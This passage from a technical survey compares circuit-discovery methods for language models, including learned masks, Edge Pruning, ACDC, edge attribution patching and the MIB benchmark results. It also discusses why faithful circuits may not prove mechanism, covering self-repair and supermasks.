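Cao and colleagues also argue that masks are less able than conventional probes to learn a task from a random network. Their results clearly support this only for names in the fully random model. In the other five comparisons, the two methods score within three points of each other, and the mask scores higher in three of the five. A stronger penalty makes the mask more selective. With $\lambda$ 25 times as large, the score for names fell from 30.83 to 3.41 in the fully random model, and from 87.94 to 72.26 in BERT.

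Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and parsing stayed high even with only 72 gates, each covering a whole weight matrix. The count excludes the classification head, whose weights are trained freely.

The open gates also indicate where in the network each task is handled. In BERT, the subnetwork for parts of speech was concentrated in the lowest layers, the one for parsing was higher, and the one for names was higher still. In the version with random layers, the open gates were spread evenly, so the order must come from BERT's training, not the method. Researchers still use subnetwork probing, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025).

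### Testing what lies outside the mask

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, put a straight-through gate on each individual weight to test whether networks reuse the same weights for the same operation. They trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. They then froze the weights and trained a separate mask on each sum.

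They also tested the inverted masks, which close every gate the original mask left open and open the rest. The table gives percentage accuracies for the mask trained on the first sum. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Network | Gates | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for the first sum | 100 | 1 |
| Feedforward | Inverted mask | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM | Mask for the first sum | 100 | 1 |
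| LSTM | Inverted mask | 2 | 100 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. When addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, the networks shared weights mainly in the input and output layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

Inverting the mask also tests for redundancy. In the example $y=\min(1,\,a+b)$, if the mask keeps only $a$, the inverted mask keeps only $b$. The output is still 1, which shows that $b$ can produce it without $a$. The feedforward network's 20% accuracy suggests that the parts outside the mask could still compute the first sum to some extent.

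### Edge Pruning

A mask over weights or nodes leaves open which nodes pass information to which. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, puts a gate $z_{ji}$ on the edge from each node $j$ to each later node $i$. The output of node $i$ is then

$$y_i=f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big),$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the output of node $j$ when the full model runs on the counterfactual prompt. Because each node now receives its own mixture, the nodes can no longer share one residual stream. The program has to store the output of every node separately, which takes more memory.

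Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs, plus a penalty like CoFi's that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. It was hard to remove enough edges with edge gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate to each node and multiplied it by the gates on the node's outgoing edges. Closing a node's gate therefore removes all of its outgoing edges.

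The method was tested on an IOI dataset with 30 sentence patterns, using sentences held out from training. A circuit with 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model, compared with 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random. Training used 200 examples and took 46 minutes. With 100,000 examples and the same number of training steps, it took 51 minutes and the divergence fell to 0.20.

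Nobody knows the true circuit for most models, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers built with Tracr, which translates a written program into transformer weights. One program computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly.

They also compared the effect of removing an edge from the circuit with the effect of removing it from the full model. Every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, possibly because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. Similarly, in the $\min(1,\,a+b)$ example, removing $a$ from the full function changes nothing, but removing it from a circuit that contains only $a$ lowers the output to 0.

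The largest model they studied was CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three solved examples. Training each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
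| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Trained on instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Trained on example prompts | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the full model's edges, yet its accuracy on its own kind of prompt comes within three percentage points of the model's. However, each circuit gave a different answer from the model on 9% to 10% of these prompts.

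Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 is strong evidence that the two kinds of prompt rely on some of the same mechanisms. The differences between the circuits are harder to interpret, because in GPT-2 small, circuits for the same task differed when only the random starting point changed. Bhaskar and colleagues report only one circuit for each kind of prompt in CodeLlama-13B, so some of the differences between those two circuits may also be due to chance.

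A circuit of more than 1,000 edges is also hard to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues explain only a small part of the circuit, in which one head attends from "and" or "or" to the word before it, and a later head attends from the next value to the "and" or "or". They suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression, but have not tested this.

Edge Pruning needs less computation if it starts with fewer edges. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first selects promising edges with attribution patching, then trains a mask over only those edges. It reports a 46% gain in speed with no loss of faithfulness.

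### Other objectives and other replacements

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, returned to gates on nodes but trained gates for whole attention and MLP layers, heads and single neurons at the same time. Closing a layer's gate also prunes everything inside the layer. As in Edge Pruning, a closed gate substitutes activations from a counterfactual prompt, but the program does not need to store every node's output separately.

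In GPT-2 small, the method trained 55,465 gates in about six minutes, using less than a fifth of the memory that Edge Pruning used. On IOI, it removed 76% of the heads and half of the MLP layers. On completing a range of years, it kept only 9 of the 144 heads. It also ran on Llama-3.1-8B with a single GPU. Unlike Edge Pruning, it does not identify the connections between the surviving nodes.

Besides the penalty, the objective of Haider and colleagues includes the KL divergence from the full model and a term that rewards a large logit difference between the right and wrong answers, up to a set margin. These two terms can conflict. On IOI, their circuit preferred the right name more strongly than Edge Pruning's did, with a logit difference of 5.0 compared with 3.6, but its output was further from the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.47 compared with 0.17.

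An objective can also combine several requirements. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that retrieve the value of a variable in arithmetic problems. They specified how patching the right components should affect the output for several kinds of prompt pair, and trained a mask to meet all these conditions. The mask selected 9 of about 1,600 attention heads and one MLP layer.

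Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, changed the replacement value. Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant $c$ that does the least damage on average:

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal L(x;\,a\to c)\big].$$

This constant is learned, like the values $b$ in De Cao's LSTM experiments, but with the opposite aim, which is to preserve the behaviour. Zero ablation can do damage unrelated to the information that the component supplied. Optimal ablation keeps this damage as small as a constant replacement can, so more of the remaining loss reflects that information.

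The same paper introduces uniform gradient sampling, another way to train gates. It often draws a gate's value uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses the slope of the loss there. With the other gates fixed, the average of these slopes is

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g}\,dg=\mathcal L(g=1)-\mathcal L(g=0),$$

which is exactly the difference between keeping and removing the part. The previous section used the loss $(g-0.6)^2$ as an example in which the straight-through gradient has the wrong sign. There the average slope is $0.16-0.36=-0.20$, which correctly favours keeping the gate open.

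### Masks in weight-sparse models

Circuits may be hard to read even with better masks if the model spreads each computation over many weights. Researchers at OpenAI therefore trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applies learned masks to weight-sparse transformers on 20 tasks in Python code. Each task requires the model to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. Each gate in the mask covers one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one channel through which a layer takes input from or adds to the residual stream. A closed gate fixes the activation at its average over the training text. In the forward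 pass, a threshold sets each gate to exactly 0 or 1. The backward pass replaces the threshold's slope with that of a smooth curve.

The objective adds the number of open gates to the task loss. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Results depended heavily on training settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task.

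At the same loss on the task, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

- In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
- A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

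Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The researchers described this with 7 nodes and 4 edges. They then predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the inputs used to find the circuit.

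To get these very small circuits, the researchers trained masks and then removed some remaining unnecessary nodes by hand, spending about a day on each circuit they interpreted. Their description of the bracket circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, partly because of redundancy. One attention layer computes the nesting depth and the next mostly amplifies it, so the researchers removed the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first's to compensate.

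Mean ablation was chosen because counterfactual prompts had produced incomplete circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a mask trained on these pairs can leave out the nodes that copy the name, even though the model needs those nodes. Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average over the training text, which erases the name as well, so the circuit has to include the nodes that carry it.

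The researchers also ablated the circuits and left the rest of each model intact, much as Csordás and colleagues had done with inverted masks. Performance collapsed, so the parts outside the circuits could not do the tasks alone.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, which rules out the method for the largest models. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the maps to transfer the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

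A mask trained on one task also doesn't show what the same weights do on other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore studies single weights without restricting the analysis to one task. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

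## Do gradient scores or learned masks recover circuits better?

Researchers have directly compared how well gradient scores and learned masks find the circuit for a given behaviour, usually alongside methods that patch edges exactly. Which method does better depends heavily on how they measure success. Some tests count the edges a method's circuit shares with one that people found by hand. Others run the circuit and compare its output with the full model's.

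### Greedy removal against masks and head scores

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which uses exact patching to try removing edges one at a time, working from the output back towards the input. At each node, it replaces one incoming edge's activation with the value from the counterfactual prompt and measures how much the KL divergence from the full model rises. If the rise is below a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays removed for the rest of the run. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

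ACDC can handle some redundancy because it tests each removal in the partly pruned model. In the earlier example $y=\min(1,\,a+b)$ with $a=b=1$, removing $a$ changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Removing $b$ would then lower the output from 1 to 0, so $b$ stays. If ACDC had tested $b$ first, it would have kept $a$ instead. The threshold limits the loss from each removal but not the total, so many small losses can add up.

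On the task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they included all five of that circuit's component types.

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over nodes, and with Michel's head-importance score. They adapted both to use counterfactual activations and to cover MLP layers and the queries, keys and values of heads. The adapted head score is the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate, normalised within each layer, so the experiment was also an early comparison of gradient scores with learned masks.

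For each method, they produced circuits of many sizes and compared the edges with those of the circuit found by hand. They summarised the comparison with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if a method ranks every edge of that circuit above every other edge, and about 0.5 if the order is random. The table gives each method's AUC with KL divergence and with the task's own metric, such as the logit difference. The last two rows are for small transformers compiled from known programs.

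| Task | ACDC, KL | Mask, KL | ACDC, task metric | Mask, task metric | Head score, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Range of years | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Fraction of "x" characters | – | – | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reversing a list | – | – | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

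ACDC did best on all three language tasks with KL divergence, but with the task metric it did best only on Python documentation. The table leaves out the head score's AUCs with KL divergence. They were between 0.69 and 0.81, but they are hard to interpret because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the full model.

The mask did better than the gradient-based head score on two of the three language tasks and worse on IOI. Counting edges put both methods at a disadvantage, because they select nodes and keep every edge between the surviving ones. When Conmy and colleagues compared nodes instead, the mask beat the head score on all three language tasks, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94 against 0.63 to 0.89.

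Some of the lowest values may partly reflect how the curves were drawn. ACDC and the mask need a separate run for each circuit size, and the curve between two runs is drawn for the worst case. The head score gives a complete ranking, so its curve has no such gaps.

The replacement value mattered more than the method. With zero ablation and KL divergence, the mask's AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.428 on Python documentation and from 0.806 to 0.163 on the range of years. Zero ablation helped on the two compiled transformers, where it let ACDC recover both circuits perfectly.

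The reference circuits are uncertain. Researchers found them through a limited number of patching experiments, so they probably contain unnecessary edges and miss some important ones. The IOI circuit, which has 1,041 edges, includes heads that push the model away from the right answer. ACDC never found these heads when it used the logit difference, and found them only at very low thresholds when it used KL divergence.

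Conmy and colleagues therefore also measured KL divergence directly on induction, the task of completing a word that appeared earlier in the text. ACDC did slightly better than the other two methods at equal numbers of edges when circuits had more than 20 edges. As a control, they ran all three methods on a copy of the network that had been reset to remove what it learned in training. The mask and the head score still found subnetworks that partly matched the reset network's output, especially with zero ablation. This suggests that both are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

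### Edge attribution patching against greedy removal

Syed and colleagues repeated the comparison with EAP, which scores edges instead of nodes. EAP had the highest AUC on the IOI and year-range tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the Python documentation task.

This result is surprising if EAP only approximates exact patching. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the exact effects on Python documentation, where the model is small enough to patch every edge. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the exact effects were on average about half as large as the estimates. For the edges with the largest errors, the exact effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, while the gradient estimate kept growing.

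A weak fit can still give a good circuit because AUC depends only on the order of the edges. Doubling every estimate would not change that order. Most edges have effects close to zero, and finding the circuit mainly requires separating these from the rest. By contrast, $R^2$ depends strongly on a few edges with very large estimates.

EAP may also outperform ACDC for a reason unrelated to gradients. EAP ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so it can keep an edge that pushes the output away from the right answer. When ACDC uses the logit difference as its metric, it removes such edges because removing them improves the metric. As with Michel's pruning order, the comparison does not separate the effect of using a gradient from the effect of ignoring the sign.

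EAP and ACDC also work well together. On Python documentation, running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges EAP kept recovered the reference circuit better than EAP alone, and ACDC had far fewer edges to test.

### Edge Pruning against both

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small, judging circuits by their output on sentences held out from training. The methods performed similarly on IOI with a single sentence pattern and on choosing "he" or "she" after a name, until the circuits became very small. On IOI with 30 patterns and on completing a range of years, the output of Edge Pruning's circuits was clearly closer to the full model's.

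The next table shows the results for IOI with 30 patterns when each circuit kept 3.4% of the edges. All the runs used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time (s) | KL, 400 examples | Time (s) | KL, 100,000 examples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

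If the full model were certain of the right name, a KL divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit gives that name a probability of 78%. ACDC's 0.92 would mean a probability of 40%, and EAP's 3.47 would mean 3%. Choosing between the two names at random would give 50%. Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges to match the output of ACDC's circuit, which had 3.2%.

EAP's poor result here is consistent with its high AUC in the earlier test. A high AUC requires most of the important edges to rank above most of the unimportant ones. A working circuit also needs complete routes from input to output, and one missing edge can break a route. The 30 sentence patterns make this harder because the circuit has to contain the routes for all of them.

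Edge Pruning had an advantage in this test because it trained on the same KL divergence that the test measured, while EAP cannot use KL divergence. But Edge Pruning also found circuits with larger logit differences on IOI, so the choice of measure does not explain its whole lead.

EAP's time for 100,000 examples overstates how long it needs, because its circuits were no better than with 200 examples, which took 21 seconds. Edge Pruning's time barely changed with more examples because the number of training steps stayed at 3,000. ACDC took about 0.6 seconds per edge with 200 examples. At that speed, testing the 3.87 million edges of CodeLlama-13B would take 26 days, even if each pass were as fast as one through GPT-2 small.

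The experiment does not show whether training gates on edges is better than training them on nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues left out other mask methods, writing that these had done much worse than ACDC in the 2023 comparison. But with KL divergence, the AUC of the mask over nodes was within 0.05 of ACDC's on every language task in that comparison.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these studies used its own data, models and measures. Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to test methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track has four kinds of task: IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB pairs a model with a task only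 if the model is right at least 75% of the time.

Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual. Faithfulness $f$ is the ratio that Marks and colleagues used for feature circuits, here with counterfactual activations in place of averages. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with everything replaced, and 1 if its logit difference equals the full model's. Instead of choosing one circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ for circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and compute two areas:

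$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 \left|1-f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The two measures differ because a circuit can favour the right answer more than the full model does if it leaves out parts that work against that answer. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the version of EAP-IG that blends the word embeddings had a CPR of 1.85, so its circuits' logit differences were on average well above the model's.

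Circuits with an average faithfulness of 1.85 must have a CMD of at least 0.85, but the same method's reported CMD is 0.03, so the two figures must come from different circuits. Presumably one set of circuits keeps the edges with the most positive scores and the other keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

CMD is more informative about large circuits than small ones. If faithfulness stays at 0 until a circuit has half the edges and then rises in a straight line to 1, CMD is $0.5+0.25=0.75$, close to what random circuits scored in the benchmark. But circuits with less than 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. A method whose circuits are useless up to 2% and perfect from 5% would score 0.035, which looks excellent. Researchers usually want small circuits because they are easier to understand, so a difference between 0.02 and 0.03 doesn't help them much in choosing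 a method.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known circuit for IOI. For this model they report the AUC over edges, as in the 2023 comparison, but here the reference circuit is known to be correct.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (CMD) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (CMD) | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
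| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The learned mask does about as well as EAP-IG on IOI but much worse on multiple choice, possibly because the multiple-choice dataset has only 110 training examples. In the known-circuit test, the mask's AUC is in the middle of the range for gradient scores on edges. The mask was trained with uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson introduced with optimal ablation, so these results may not hold for Edge Pruning.

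The benchmark has no mask results for Gemma and Llama because the mask needed too much memory, so it compares masks with gradient scores only in models of up to half a billion parameters. Exact patching took too long on the larger models.

Node scores do badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a kept node's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size. A circuit built from nodes therefore reaches the size limit with far fewer useful connections.

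Changing the replacement activations can affect the scores more than changing the method. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations.

### Why exact effects can lose

Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, yet it did worse on IOI in Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.15 for EAP (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge with all the others in place, whereas building a circuit removes thousands of edges together.

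In the $\min(1,\,a+b)$ example, both inputs have an exact effect of zero, so a circuit built from exact effects may leave out both. EAP-IG does better when it moves both inputs from 1 to 0 together. The output is flat over the first half of this path and has a slope of 1 with respect to each input over the second half. Each input therefore scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the effect of removing both. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found good circuits with EAP-IG even though it estimated single-edge effects inaccurately.

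Joint effects cannot be the whole explanation, because EAP does not measure them either. Backup heads may also contribute, because they can hide a main head's importance in exact patching but not in the gradient. The smaller number of examples could explain the rest.

The known-circuit result is harder to explain, because a lack of data is unlikely to be the cause. Too few examples should make the ranking more random and move the AUC towards 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, so it tended to rank edges of the true circuit below the others.

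### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues evaluated them on private test data (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined gradient scores with learned masks. It used EAP-IG scores to set the starting values of the gates in Edge Pruning, then trained the gates for 1,000 steps. The gate of a high-scoring edge starts with a high probability of staying open. Training can still recover an edge that the gradient scored too low, unlike in the hybrid method that trains gates only on edges preselected by attribution patching.

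A mask shows how strongly to keep an edge but not the edge's sign, meaning whether it helps or hurts the right answer. CPR depends on this sign, so Mondorf and colleagues took it from either the original EAP-IG score or the gradient with respect to the trained gate. They also tried averaging the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and averaging these three with the trained mask.

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 small | CPR: IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
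|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Mask started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of three gradient scores | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Training the mask raised the average CPR by 0.16, but almost all of the gain came from IOI in GPT-2 small. On the other two combinations of task and model, the mask performed about as well as the scores it started from. The mask also had an advantage because Mondorf and colleagues tuned its training settings to improve CPR and CMD on validation data. They did not report results for a mask trained from a standard initialization, so we can't tell how much starting from the EAP-IG scores helped.

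Averaging all four methods gave the highest CPR on every combination, though on one it tied with the average of the three gradient scores. On CMD, it only matched EAP-IG. Averaging therefore helped find circuits that favour the right answer, but not circuits that behave more like the model.

A second team, led by Yaniv Nikankin, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they chose edges from them. An edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so the team recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the greedy choice of edges with an optimisation over the whole circuit. This gave a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI in all four models. But on multiple choice in Llama the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG in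 the original benchmark.

The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On IOI, the resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where they were not much better than random circuits.

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric. They did not compare running times, so a small gain in the table may have taken far more computation.

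### Results from 2026

Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which takes one gradient from a simplified backward pass, on all the benchmark's tasks in Llama-3.1. The table gives the CMD for each task.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
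| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

They describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average only ties with plain EAP's. They also tried more than one version of RelP and reported the best. More notably, averaging gradients along a path did not help in the largest model, although it had helped greatly on IOI in Qwen-2.5. The comparison does not include learned masks.

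In practice, gradient scores remain the usual first choice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) presents a library of thirteen methods for finding circuits and recommends the gradient method EAP-IG as the default. The library also includes IBCircuit, which trains a mask for 1,000 epochs by default. It uses only clean prompts, so it works when nobody can write suitable counterfactuals. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation used to test circuits can reverse the ranking of the methods, so they include several tests instead of a single faithfulness score.

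### Costs and typical failures

The times in this table are from the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues on IOI with 200 examples in GPT-2 small.

| Family | Cost | Memory | Granularity | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point (EAP) | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair; 21 seconds | About the same as an ordinary backward pass, plus saved activations | Nodes, edges, neurons or features | Misses saturated or cancelling effects; the top edges may not form complete routes |
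| Averaged gradients (EAP-IG) | About five times as many backward passes when blending embeddings; more when blending activations layer by layer | Similar to EAP | Same as EAP | Scores do not equal the effects of single patches; gains over EAP vary by model and task |
| Exact patching | One forward pass per edge and prompt pair | A forward pass, plus saved activations | Any part, but too slow for all edges of a large model | Gives interchangeable parts no credit |
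| Greedy removal (ACDC) | One forward pass per edge and prompt pair; over 5 hours | Similar to exact patching | Edges | Depends on the order of removal, the threshold and the metric |
| Mask over nodes | A training run for each circuit size | Less than a mask over edges | Layers, heads or neurons | Keeps unnecessary edges between surviving nodes |
| Mask over edges (Edge Pruning) | A training run for each circuit size; 46 minutes | Stores every node's output separately; 32 GPUs for a 13-billion-parameter model | Edges | Different starting points give different circuits; backups may be missing |

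## Does a high score or a surviving mask prove that a part is responsible?

When a circuit's output stays close to the full model's, it is tempting to conclude that the circuit is how the model performs the task, but that is a stronger claim. Three claims need separate evidence:

- Removing the part changes the output. To test this, one ablates the part and leaves the rest of the model intact. Activation patching does this, and gradient scores estimate the result.
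- The selected parts suffice for the behaviour. To test this, one ablates everything else. Mask training searches for parts that pass this test.
- The selected parts are the mechanism the model uses. No single ablation can establish this. Better evidence comes from correctly predicting what the intact model will do on new inputs, as with the very long nested lists that misled the bracket circuit. One can also swap in an activation that should carry a different meaning and check that the output changes accordingly.

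A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how the claims come apart. It has two on/off inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, and the output is the XOR of all six nodes. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the output is always $x_2$. A removed node contributes 0.

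| Nodes kept | Output |
|---|---|
| All six | $x_2$ |
| All except $v_1$ | 0 |
| All except $v_2$ | $x_1\oplus x_2$ |
| Only $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Only $v_2$ and $v_4$ | $x_2$ |

Removing any one of the first five nodes changes the output for some inputs. Yet a circuit containing only $v_1$ matches the network's output on every possible input, and so does a circuit containing only $v_2$ and $v_4$, which calculates it differently. Comparing outputs therefore cannot show which circuit, if either, is the mechanism.

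### Self-repair

A part can also matter in the intact model even though removing it changes little. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. Later parts of the models made up for some of the loss. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

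One cause is the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its length. Suppose the stream has length 10 and, before this division, contributes 8 to a logit, with 2 of that coming from the head. The logit is 8/10 = 0.8, and the head's share is 0.2. Without the head, the stream might have length 9, and the logit would be 6/9 = 0.67. The logit falls by only 0.13, not 0.2, because the remaining contributions are divided by 9 instead of 10. Rushing and Nanda also found a second cause, which they call anti-erasure. A few neurons normally erase part of what the head writes, and they erase less once the head is gone.

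A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a part. Ablating the part together with its suspected backups, or restoring its clean activation in a counterfactual run, may reveal a hidden role.

### Can a mask create the behaviour it finds?

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou and colleagues multiplied the weights of an untrained network by a mask of zeros and ones. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%, although every remaining weight still had its random starting value. They called such masks supermasks, and with a better search they reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of an untrained image network that matched a smaller, trained network on ImageNet.

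These networks had random, frozen weights and had learned nothing, so the masks must have created the ability rather than uncovered it. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't ensure that a mask reveals an ability the network already had. Testing on new inputs doesn't ensure this either, because a function created by a mask can generalise like any other learned function.

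Coarse gates reduce the risk because there are fewer of them, and an on/off mask can store at most one bit per gate. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and about 124 million weights, so a mask over heads can store at most 144 bits about the task, while one over weights can store up to about 124 million. A mask over the model's roughly 32,000 edges falls in between.

A more direct test is to run the same search on a network that cannot have learned the behaviour. Subnetwork probing did this with randomised versions of BERT, and only the difference in accuracy between the trained and randomised versions counted as evidence about BERT. Random masks are a weaker control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of its circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and the circuits always did better. This rules out luck, but a supermask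 in an untrained network would pass the same test.

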